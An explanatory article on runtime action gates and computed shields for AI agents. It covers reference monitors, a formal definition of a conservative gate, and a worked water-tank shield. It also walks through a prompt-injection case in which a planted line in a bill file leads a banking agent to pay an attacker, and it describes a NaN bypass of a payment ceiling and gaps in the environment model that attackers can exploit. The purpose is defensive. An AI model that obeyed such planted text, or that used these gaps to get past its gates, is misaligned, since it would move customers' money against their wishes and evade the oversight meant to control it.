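# Robustness of runtime shields and action gates for AI agents under adversarial pressure

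## What is an action gate, and what does it mean for one to stay conservative?

An action gate is a program that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent can change. The agent is usually a language model connected to tools such as a payment service or a mailbox. When the agent proposes an action, the gate checks it against a set of rules, called the policy, and allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person. The action has no effect until the gate allows it. Many gates are hand-written checks; a shield is a gate that engineers compute from a formal safety specification and a model of the environment.

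The hard case is an attacker who wants a forbidden action to go through. The attacker rarely needs to break into anything, because agents read emails, web pages and files that strangers wrote, and that text can change what the agent proposes. The gate's robustness then depends on whether the text can also change what the gate allows.

### From text to tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model can then emit a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and gives values for its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never executes the request itself. Usually, the developer's application reads the call, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and this loop repeats until the model stops requesting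 tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for OpenAI's models. An action gate runs after the call arrives and before the code executes.

At that point a payment is still only data: a tool name, an account number and an amount. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a gate in which the host program intercepts the call at this stage and treats it as untrusted. The program takes a snapshot of the authoritative records and derives the facts the policy needs, which serve as the gate's evidence. An agent cannot get a refund through by asserting that the customer has approved it, because the approval has to be in the records.

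Some calls never cross this gap. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers and normally reports the call to the developer's application after it has finished, so a gate inside the application cannot stop it.

A cruder control is to leave dangerous tools off the list, but this does not help with an agent that pays bills, since it needs the payment tool. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes between which tools an agent may call and whether a particular call, with its specific argument values, is permissible. A format check does not settle whether a call is permissible, because an attacker's account number can be correctly formatted. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools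 are available, but by default none checks argument values against a policy before execution. In a test against a mock backend, LangChain's standard dispatcher executed a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add the check themselves if they know it is missing.

### A bill with an extra line

The example used from here on combines a banking task and an attacker goal from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents that handle untrusted data. In the task, a customer asks the agent to pay the bill in a text file. The attacker's goal is to get as much money as possible sent to their own account. In the combined example, the customer asks the agent to pay the December bill, and the agent calls a tool to read the file. The file lists the electricity company's account and an amount of £120. Below that, someone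 has added a line telling the agent to pay a different account as well.

The model receives the whole file as text, in the same stream as the customer's request, and may respond with two well-formed payment calls. This is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it.

The setting is realistic. Blue41's *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant* describes a test on a real bank's assistant, though Blue41 sells monitoring for such systems. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with a crafted text in the description field. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it produced a fake request to log in again, even though the bank already had filters in place. No money moved in this controlled demonstration because the attack worked through the assistant's reply, but a similar text could reach an assistant that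 can make payments.

Mellafe Zuvic reports sandbox tests of 27 models in which planted text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. The twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the fifteen flagship models did so in 19%. Whether an attempt would cost anyone money depends on what the application does with the call.

### The reference monitor

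The idea of a separate checking program is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share, any one of whom might be malicious. The report's central concept is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised uses. It comes with three conditions:

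- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked. Security engineers now call this complete mediation.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

Anderson showed how one Honeywell system failed the requirements for a monitor. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system switched that confinement off while working on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to analyse.

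The conditions carry over to tool calls almost unchanged. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three for its gate, ARM. ARM is the only route between the model and the tool server, runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and consists of four deterministic layers that can each be tested separately. Whether mediation is complete depends on the deployment, because an agent that also has a command line with network access may be able to reach the server another way. Testing each layer separately also falls well short of what Anderson asked for. A gate that relies on an LLM judge, a language model that rules on the call, falls even further short, since nobody can yet analyse such a model completely.

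### What happens by default

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* three years after Anderson's work. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces its page of design principles for a university course. Two of those principles matter most here.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should deny access by default and list the conditions for granting it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a gap in a list of permissions blocks something legitimate and a user complains, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions allows something harmful and, in normal use, nobody finds out. Some agent gates deny by default and others allow by default. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that blocks a call when a denial rule applies and otherwise allows it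 when an allow rule applies. If neither applies, FORGE uses the default the operator chose. An operator who chooses "allow" has to anticipate every bad case.

A gate is fail-closed if it refuses whenever its evidence is missing, malformed or in error. This is easy to get wrong. An early prototype of Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, had a payment ceiling, but a test bypassed it with an amount of NaN, the special value computers use for an undefined number. Checking whether NaN is larger than another number returns false, so a rule that refuses only amounts above the ceiling lets NaN through. The repaired version requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling, and refuses on any error.

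Massacci points out that the argument for failing safely assumes that denied access is a safe state. Blocking payment of an electricity bill is more or less safe, though it incurs a late fee, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may not be safe.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should run with only the privileges its job requires. For the banking agent, that might mean permission to read one file and make one payment under a limit, rather than full access to the account. This reduces what an injection can achieve but does not prevent one.

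### What the attacker can do

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, set out a threat model that they describe as standard in this field. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, such as the bill. The attacker is also adaptive, meaning that they know the design, including the defence, and can keep adjusting the attack to it. They cannot reach the model's weights or the gate itself. Some designs specify how much the attacker knows. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), for example, assumes that the attacker knows the gate's algorithm and the labels that record where each value came from. This is consistent with another principle on Saltzer and Schroeder's list, that a protection mechanism should not depend on an attacker's ignorance of it.

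A stricter version drops any assumption about the agent. Palumbo and colleagues treat it as an untrusted component that may attempt any action, and *Agenra* (2026) aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The model's own resistance to injection therefore no longer counts toward the system's security, but the cause of a bad call also stops mattering. In Mellafe Zuvic's example, a model with a hidden trigger trained into its weights makes a payment call that looks just like one caused by a doctored bill, and the gate refuses both on the same ground. The stricter version is also simpler to test, since an evaluator can submit forbidden calls directly without first getting a model to make them.

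A gate always depends on some things working correctly without any check on them. These make up the trusted base, which is usually larger than the gate. In *Agenra*, the application must correctly describe what each tool does, classify the sources of data and control who issues approvals. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy faithfully expresses what the user wants. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts the call could then corrupt the rule as well. Most designs also trust the customer's own message, but Narisetty and colleagues note that a customer can be tricked into pasting in a stranger's text.

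### Wrong answers, and the meaning of "conservative"

A gate can make two kinds of error. In a false allow, it permits an action that the policy forbids, such as the payment to the attacker's account. In a false block, it refuses an action that the policy permits, such as the £120 payment to the electricity company. Both terms are defined relative to the policy. If the operator mistakenly set the payment limit at £5,000 instead of £500, a payment of £4,000 is not a false allow, because the policy permits it.

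Counting false allows over a set of known attacks measures how the gate did on those attacks. "Conservative" is meant to capture something more general, and the way to define it is to compare two runs. Let *T* stand for the trusted inputs: the customer's request, the policy, the bank's own records, any approvals. Let *u*₀ be the untrusted text as it would have been without the attacker, and *u* the text after the attacker has worked on it. Write *A*(*T*, *u*) for the set of actions the gate would allow. The gate is conservative if, for every *T*, *u*₀ and *u* within the threat model,

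*A*(*T*, *u*) ⊆ *A*(*T*, *u*₀).

In words: change only the attacker's text, and the set of allowed actions must not grow. It may shrink.

A saved-payee gate for the banking agent allows payments of up to £500 to accounts that the customer stored earlier. A bill-matching gate allows payments to any account that appears in the bill the customer asked the agent to pay. Although this ties the payment to the request, the bill-matching gate is not conservative, because it allows a payment only to the electricity company with the clean file but also allows one to the attacker with the doctored file. The saved-payee gate is conservative because nothing in the file affects its list. An attacker could still change the bill from £120 to £480 and the payment would go through, since the gate would have allowed £480 with the clean file too. A gate can be conservative even if the set of actions it originally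 allowed was too broad, and keeping that set small is the job of least privilege.

An evaluator can check this without running a model. They submit the same payment call twice, once with the clean file in the record and once with the doctored one, and check whether a refusal with the clean file becomes an approval with the doctored one. Sequences of calls need more care. Suppose the agent can also save new payees, and it follows a planted instruction to save the attacker's account before paying. The account is then already on the saved list when the agent makes the payment, so testing the payment alone reveals nothing wrong. The comparison therefore has to start before the agent reads the file, and *T* can contain only what trusted people and systems put there.

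The saved-payee gate blocks an honest first bill from a new plumber, whose account number appears only in the bill. Dongol (2026) addresses this problem in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*. The classical requirement is that untrusted inputs have no influence on trusted outputs. (Its counterpart for secrets is noninterference, which *PACE* (2026) uses as a yardstick without claiming to meet it.) Dongol observes that a useful agent breaks the classical requirement by design, because it pays the amount stated in the invoice. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that reads the invoice as data and never obeys instructions in it. Under this definition, an invoice that gets the agent to make a second payment, or to delete an email afterwards, counts as a successful attack, but one that instructs the agent to change the payee to Mallory does not, because the reference agent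 would also pay Mallory if the payee field contained that name.

That standard is reasonable for deciding whether a model has obeyed a stranger, but it seems too lenient for a gate on payments, because a customer who pays a fraudster loses the money even if a perfectly obedient agent would have made the same payment. Under the two-run definition, the changed payee counts as growth, and a new payee needs confirmation from a trusted source, such as the customer.

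### Why refusing everything passes

A gate that refuses every call satisfies the definition, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The banking agent behind such a gate would be safe but unable to pay bills. Similarly, a defence that only removes behaviour can never violate Dongol's criterion, which doesn't cover availability.

A safety figure needs to be paired with a utility figure for the same agent on the same tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues use three measures. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met, and benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the customer's task without harmful side effects while an injection is present. This last measure helps reveal whether an attacker can make the gate block legitimate actions.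 For example, if the gate is fail-closed, garbage in the amount field may be enough to leave the bill unpaid.

Even the attack success rate is hard to interpret without the utility figures. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

Mellafe Zuvic reports both how many attacks ScopeGate let through and how many legitimate calls it refused. It allowed none of 48 prepared bypass attempts, and none of 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. It also refused none of 10 legitimate calls, but that is a small sample. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of all legitimate calls would still allow all ten about one time in eighteen.

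## How is a shield computed from a safety specification?

An engineer can write the saved-payee gate by hand because it only compares one call with one list. Writing a gate by hand is harder when an action does no harm itself but makes harm unavoidable a few steps later. For such cases engineers use a shield, where an algorithm works out which actions to refuse. The method comes from circuit design and robotics, so its standard examples are traffic lights and water tanks.

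### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program just before a step that would break the rules. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about future steps or what the program would have done with other inputs. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens. Formally, a set *P* of permitted runs is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.

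"Never pay an account that is not on the saved list" is a safety property. "The electricity bill eventually gets paid" is not, because the payment could still come after any finite wait, so a monitor could never detect a violation.

Schneider enforces a safety property with a security automaton, a state machine that reads each step before it happens. If the machine's current state has a transition for the step, the step goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor stops the program. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the "file read" state has no transition for sending. The same automaton would stop the banking agent from emailing anyone after it had opened the bill.

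A monitor cannot check in this way whether a gate is conservative, because that requires comparing two runs and a monitor observes only one. Schneider makes the same point about rules on information flow, and adds that a monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one. The saved-payee list is an example of such a stricter rule.

Some safety properties also can't be enforced by a monitor. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) distinguish actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block the login, but it can't enforce "every request gets a delivery within three time units" because the violation happens on a clock tick. For a rule to be enforceable, every violation must happen at an action the monitor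 can block. If a finite automaton can describe the rule, an algorithm can decide whether this condition holds and build the monitor, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so large rules may be impractical. Similarly, a payment gate can refuse a transfer but can't stop a due date from passing.

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can alter the stream of actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analyse edit automata, which can suppress or insert actions. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while reporting success to the program, then release the series once it is complete and valid. Databases handle transactions this way, so that either every step takes effect or none does. Edit automata can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as a rule that a program which does anything at all must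 eventually write an audit entry.

A monitor can simulate an action and decide later whether to allow it only while the action's effects stay under the monitor's control. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. A transfer to another bank has the same problem. The gate therefore has to decide whether to allow an agent's most consequential actions before they run, using the information it has at that moment.

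### From a formula to a table of allowed actions

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. One of its examples is a traffic-light controller at a crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate code for optimising traffic, but only a few properties are critical, such as never showing green to both roads. The shield reads the controller's output and corrects any output that would break one of these properties. It can't halt the controller instead, because a traffic light always has to show something.

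Bloem and colleagues require a shield to ensure that the combined system of controller and shield always satisfies the critical properties, and to change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. The engineer does not have to analyse the controller, so the shield works just as well around a component that nobody can inspect. This is a large part of its appeal for AI agents.

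In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They stress planning ahead. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet. Their worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank, but a smaller tank is enough to show every step of the method.

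The small tank must stay at levels 1 to 9. Whenever the valve opens, it must stay open for at least two steps to limit wear. An open valve raises the level by 0, 1 or 2 per step, depending on how much water people draw. When the valve is closed, the level stays the same or falls by 1.

The engineer first writes the requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of steps. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

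G(1 ≤ level ≤ 9) ∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → XX open)

The second half means that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must also be open at the step after that. A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton that keeps just enough history to detect a violation. Here it must track whether the valve is closed, has been open for one step, or has been open for longer. Any violation leads to an error state.

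The next component is a model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It lists how the tank's level can change after each action, without probabilities. It can be much coarser than the real system, but it has to include everything the real system can do. For the small tank, combining it with the automaton gives 27 states (nine levels times three valve histories) plus the error state.

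The algorithm treats these states as positions in a two-player game. The controller opens or closes the valve, and the environment then picks any change of level that the model permits. The controller loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. Since the environment may make the worst choice every time, a winning strategy avoids unsafe states under any level changes the model permits.

To solve the game, the algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. Write Post(*s*, *a*) for the set of states that the environment can bring about after action *a* in state *s*. Start with *W*₀, the set of all safe states, and repeat:

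*W*ₙ₊₁ = { *s* ∈ *W*ₙ : Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*ₙ for at least one action *a* }

Each round removes the states from which every action could lead out of the current set. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set *W* is the winning region. In each state *s*, the shield then allows exactly the actions *a* with Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*.

In the tank, the first round removes two states: levels 8 and 9 with the valve open for only one step. The valve must stay open for another step there, and a rise of 2 would overflow the tank. The second round removes nothing, because every remaining state has at least one good action. But opening a closed valve at level 6 could now lead to one of the removed states, so the shield refuses it. The result is a small table:

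| Valve so far | Shield allows "open" at | Shield allows "close" at |
|---|---|---|
| closed | levels 1–5 | levels 2–9 |
| open for one step | levels 1–7 | never |
| open for two steps or more | levels 1–7 | levels 2–9 |

At level 6, the shield blocks opening a closed valve but allows a valve that has been open for two steps to stay open. The action and level are the same in both cases and only the history differs, so checking the current action alone would not be enough. The shield for the larger tank works the same way. That tank's valve must keep each setting for three seconds and can add 2 litres per second, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states.

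Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield refuses an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking it could lead to a violation that no later choice can prevent. The shield therefore has no false allows or false blocks relative to the model.

Solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states, and that number multiplies with every variable the engineer adds. This growth is the main practical limit on shields computed in advance.

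### Filtering beforehand or correcting afterwards

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and the agent picks from it. A post-posed shield lets the agent pick freely, passes the action on if the table allows it, and otherwise substitutes an allowed one. The agent may also rank its actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked one that is allowed. Both kinds of shield use the same winning region and give the same safety guarantee.

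The post-posed version is practical because it works with an agent that has finished training and was never designed to have a shield. Its weakness is the action it substitutes for an unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any fixed action from the winning region, which is fine for a valve with two settings but not for payments, where the gate could swap one payee for another. A payment gate would normally substitute "do nothing", and solving the game shows whether that is safe. In the tank example it sometimes isn't, because leaving a closed valve closed at level 1 can run the tank below its minimum.

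A shield also has to stay on after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, with and without shields. Shielded agents did better during training, but in most experiments the behavior they learned was less safe than that of agents trained without a shield. This makes sense, since an agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad move has little chance to learn to avoid it.

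Ordinary testing can miss failures that a shield catches. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task and kept the five best. None of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, yet a formal verification tool found inputs that would make each of them collide. In a further comparison, the five had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with one. The shield overrode 5% to 11% of actions, but it had to run at every step, which made the agents 31 to 40 times slower.

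To reduce that overhead, Corsi and colleagues (2024) prove in advance that the agent behaves safely in certain regions of its input space, and switch the shield off there. This requires a proof about the neural network itself. They say it is unclear how to verify a large language model, so a gate around one has to check every consequential action.

### When the environment leaves the model

Suppose the engineer's model of the tank is slightly wrong, and an open valve can actually raise the level by 3 per step. A correct shield would refuse to open a closed valve above level 3, since two steps can add 6. The shield computed earlier still allows it at levels 4 and 5. From level 4, the first step can raise the level to 7. The table permits another open step there, and the valve rule requires it, so the level can reach 10. The algorithm ran correctly on the wrong model, and a proof checker would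 accept the shield as correct for that model.

A shield's guarantee holds even against an opponent, because the game lets the environment make the worst available move at every step. A malicious person controlling the inflow could do no damage as long as the inflow stayed between 0 and 2. But the guarantee covers only the moves in the model, so an attacker's best option is to find a move that the engineer left out. If a bank's model allows only the customer to add a saved payee, the shield will hold against any doctored bill. It may fail if a support tool can also copy payees between accounts, because the model doesn't include that move.

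When the environment makes a move that the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues count the run as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In the tank example, they merge these runs into a single state from which the controller always wins. The shield permits every action in that state, by the rule for allowed actions. This makes sense in a proof of minimal interference, but it is a bad default for a security gate, because an observation that should be impossible is a strong sign that something is wrong. A fail-closed version would raise an alarm and fall back to a known safe action, if there is one.

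The obvious remedy is a more pessimistic model. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) uses one in its driving tests, where the model overestimates how fast cars accelerate and underestimates how well they brake. But a more pessimistic model also makes the shield more restrictive, sometimes suddenly. If the tank's designer allows for a rise of 4 per step, the shield permits opening a closed valve only at level 1. With a rise of 5, the winning region is empty because the level can fall to 1, where closing the valve risks running low and opening it risks an overflow. No shield exists for that model, so the designer has to change the tank or the rules.

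### Why a small probability does not stop an opponent

A shield that guards against the worst case can be too strict when that case is very unlikely. Probabilistic shields therefore model the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Könighofer and colleagues (2022) compute, for each action, the smallest achievable probability of a violation within the next *k* steps. The shield blocks an action if this probability exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set threshold.

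Because the threshold is relative, the shield always allows at least one action, however dangerous the situation. An allowed action is close to the best available, but it may still be bad. The shield also checks only *k* steps ahead, so the agent can walk into a position where every option is risky if the danger lay just beyond that limit.

Probability thresholds have a more basic problem in adversarial settings, because an attacker may control the events that the probabilities describe. Suppose a rise of 2 happens in 10% of the tank's open steps, independently each time. Opening a closed valve at level 6 overflows the tank within the two compulsory steps only if both rises are 2, which has a probability of 1%. A shield with a 5% threshold would allow it. But if someone who wants an overflow controls the inflow, they choose 2 both times, and the probability is 100%. The 1% holds only when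 people draw water for their own reasons. Similarly, the share of past bills that contained a fraudulent account number doesn't limit the probability that the next bill contains one if a fraudster is writing it.

The word "adversary" can mislead in this literature. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) calls the other agents in the environment adversaries, but each follows a fixed table of probabilities. The paper excludes truly adverse behaviour from its scope.

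More recent work drops the assumption that the probabilities are exactly known. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a set of possible probabilities from sampled data and let an imaginary opponent pick the worst ones from the set. Their shield keeps a violation budget *y*, the probability of failure it may still spend, which starts at a chosen limit such as 1%. Before an action it assigns a budget *v*(*s*′) to each possible next state *s*′, never less than a precomputed bound on the worst-case risk that remains there under the safest play. For a single action, the shield's condition is

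max over μ ∈ 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of E[*v*(*s*′)] ≤ *y*,

where 𝒫(*s*, *a*) is the set of probability distributions that the data leave open and E is the average over next states drawn from μ. So a risky action is allowed only if the budget can pay for it even under the least favourable distribution. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every behaviour the shield permits stays within the limit, and that the shield permits every behaviour that does. Both results concern the estimated model, and they carry over to the real system with the confidence of the estimates. Their experiments also show that a shield built from single best estimates can violate the safety limit.

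This helps against bad luck in sampling but does little against an attacker. If the data put the chance of a rise of 2 between 8% and 12%, the worst-case risk of opening at level 6 increases from 1% to 1.44%, but the person at the inflow can still make it 100%. Samples from ordinary operation only bound the risk under ordinary operation, so they don't account for an attacker who arrives later.

Two other papers use similar intervals. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds them from a fixed dataset and plans for the worst case within them, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model. In both, each transition has either an interval of probabilities or a probability of exactly zero, so widening the intervals never adds a transition that the model rules out, such as the tank's rise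 of 3.

A designer can still use probabilities for events that nobody chooses, such as hardware faults. But the designer should model anything an attacker can influence as the opponent's free move in the game, including every character of the bill in the banking agent's case.

### Late information and changing rules

The game so far assumes that the shield has the current state, but real systems often deliver it late. Cano Córdoba and colleagues build a worst-case delay into the game. The shield computes every state that could have resulted from the last state it received and the actions taken since, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose readings in the small tank are one step old, the valve is closed, and the last reading was 2. The true level may already be 1, so the shield has to refuse "close" at a reading of 2 and not only at 1.

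They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with a deliberately reckless driver. With longer delays the shield braked earlier, and the cars avoided collisions in every scenario. For the pedestrian crossing, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps (1.5 seconds of driving). The car occasionally entered states in which the shield had no safe action left, which the researchers attributed to rounding in the model. No violation followed, but strictly speaking the guarantee no longer held. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops these shields further and also studies what they can achieve with limited memory. The guarantee depends on the assumed maximum delay, so it does not cover an attacker who can hold up the data for longer.

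When a shield receives only partial observations of the state, it has to account for every state consistent with them, which makes the computation much larger. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel.

Online shields avoid computing the whole table. Könighofer and colleagues (2022) analyse only the states the agent could soon reach, and they do this while the agent is still carrying out its previous decision. This suits large or changing environments, but there is no upper limit on how long the analysis takes. They recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait for the answer. A delay of a few seconds is usually safe for a bank transfer but may not be for a car at a junction.

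The rules can also change while the agent is running. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, each of which adds a rule. Preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles is infeasible, because 400 grid cells that may or may not hold an obstacle give 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. Instead, they compute one small shield per cell in advance. At run time, they combine the shields that apply and allow only the actions that all of those shields permit.

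That intersection is only the first step, because shields that work separately can leave no action when combined. If we replace the small tank's limits with two new rules, "stay at or below 7" and "stay at or above 4", each rule has a shield on its own. But when the valve is closed at level 4, the upper limit forbids opening it and the lower limit forbids leaving it closed. The algorithm has to remove that state, then level 5, from which the tank can fall to 4, and so on until no states are left. This problem arises only when the system has to keep acting. It doesn't arise for Schneider's monitors, because they can always halt the program, and halting does not break a safety property.

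Corsi and colleagues (2025) run this removal step each time the rules change. In 70 random navigation problems, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step and was up to five times faster than computing one from scratch.

Changing shields mid-run is risky because the robot may be somewhere that the new shield cannot keep safe. Corsi and colleagues (2025) therefore treat everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle and keep the old shield in force until the new one covers the robot's position. They prove that this is safe and always leaves an action available if the obstacles stay still. The proof does not cover moving obstacles, and an approval that a customer can withdraw halfway through a task is closer to a moving obstacle than to a fixed one.

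## How do gates for language-model agents decide on a tool call?

The water tank shield needed a short list of actions, a model of every way the environment could respond, and a rule in temporal logic, but a banking agent comes with none of these.

A language-model agent's actions are tool calls with open-ended arguments. A British payment names a six-digit sort code, an eight-digit account number and an amount. With amounts up to £500 in whole pence, that makes about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible calls, whereas the tank's controller had two. A rule can still cover them all by testing a property of the argument, such as whether the account is on the saved list. The missing environment model is a bigger problem. Nobody can list what the next email might contain, so the backward computation cannot be run. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise objects that shields and related methods assume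 a fixed set of actions and need either a backup policy or a model to look ahead with.

The rules are also written in prose. Palumbo and colleagues worked with the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Each domain has hundreds of lines of natural-language rules about bookings, cancellations, refunds and payments.

Most gates for language-model agents therefore check each call as it arrives without searching ahead for dead ends, which makes them closer to Schneider's monitor than to a shield. This matters little for bill payments, since the agent can stop at almost any point without much harm. The designs differ mainly in what they read before deciding, who writes their rules, and whether a language model takes part in the decision.

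### Rules over tool names and arguments

AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, is a language for writing such rules. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), a rule consists of a trigger, some predicates and an enforcement action. The banking agent's saved-payee gate could be written with a payment call as the trigger, "the payee is not on the saved list" as the predicate, and "stop" as the enforcement action. Someone has to write the rule before the bill arrives, so it still blocks payment of the new plumber's legitimate first bill.

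Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a new policy for each task instead. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when certain conditions on its arguments hold. For example:

`allow send_money when recipient == "ELECTRICITY" and amount <= 120`

Conditions in Progent's rules can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match a text pattern. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. The check does not use a model. By default, when Progent blocks a call, the agent receives an error message with the reason and continues the task.

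The model writes the initial policy from the list of tools and the customer's request, both of which are trusted. For "pay the December bill", the policy can allow the agent to read the file but can't yet specify the payee, because the request doesn't name one. After the agent reads the file, a model can propose an updated policy, and its input now includes the file's text, with the planted line.

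Progent then compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allows, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from an automatic setting the operator chose. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

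This is weaker than the definition of a conservative gate, though it sounds similar. Suppose the initial policy allows no payments. Adding either the electricity company or the attacker is then an expansion, so the approver has to tell them apart. If the model instead wrote an initial policy that allows payments to anyone, an update that restricts payments to the electricity company and the attacker is a narrowing, so Progent applies it without asking for approval. With the clean file, the update would have named only the electricity company. The attacker's text has therefore enlarged the allowed set relative to the clean run, even though the set only shrank within the doctored run.

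Turning off updates fixes this, apart from chance variation in the model's output, because the policy then depends only on trusted text. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, a fixed policy reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. The rate was even lower, at 1.0%, with updates on and every expansion approved automatically, presumably because the initial permissions were too broad and 94% of the updates narrowed them. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

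These results exclude two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, which Shi and colleagues consider outside their threat model. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Utility stayed close to that of the undefended agent on both benchmarks. Each tool call can add two model calls, one to decide whether the policy needs an update and one to write it, but Shi and colleagues report neither the delay nor the price.

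*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the concern that an attack inside a tool result could cause the update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver shows when an update would do this, but someone still has to reject the update. An operator can also write fixed rules by hand that override the model's. If one of these forbids payments over £500, no model-written rule can allow them.

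Rules of this kind don't check where a value came from. The condition `recipient == "ELECTRICITY"` gives the same result whether the agent got the name from the customer or from a stranger's file.

### Tracking where values came from

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. It derives the steps and the flow of data between them from the user's request. For the December bill, the plan might be to read the file, extract the payee and the amount, and make one payment. The planted line cannot add a second payment because the plan is already fixed when the agent reads it.

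Text in the file may still influence which payee the extraction step returns, so CaMeL also records the source of each value. A policy can then require the customer to confirm a payee that came from the file.

Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and affects utility. CaMeL is poorly suited to a request such as "do what Alice's email asks", because the steps are unknown until the agent has read the email.

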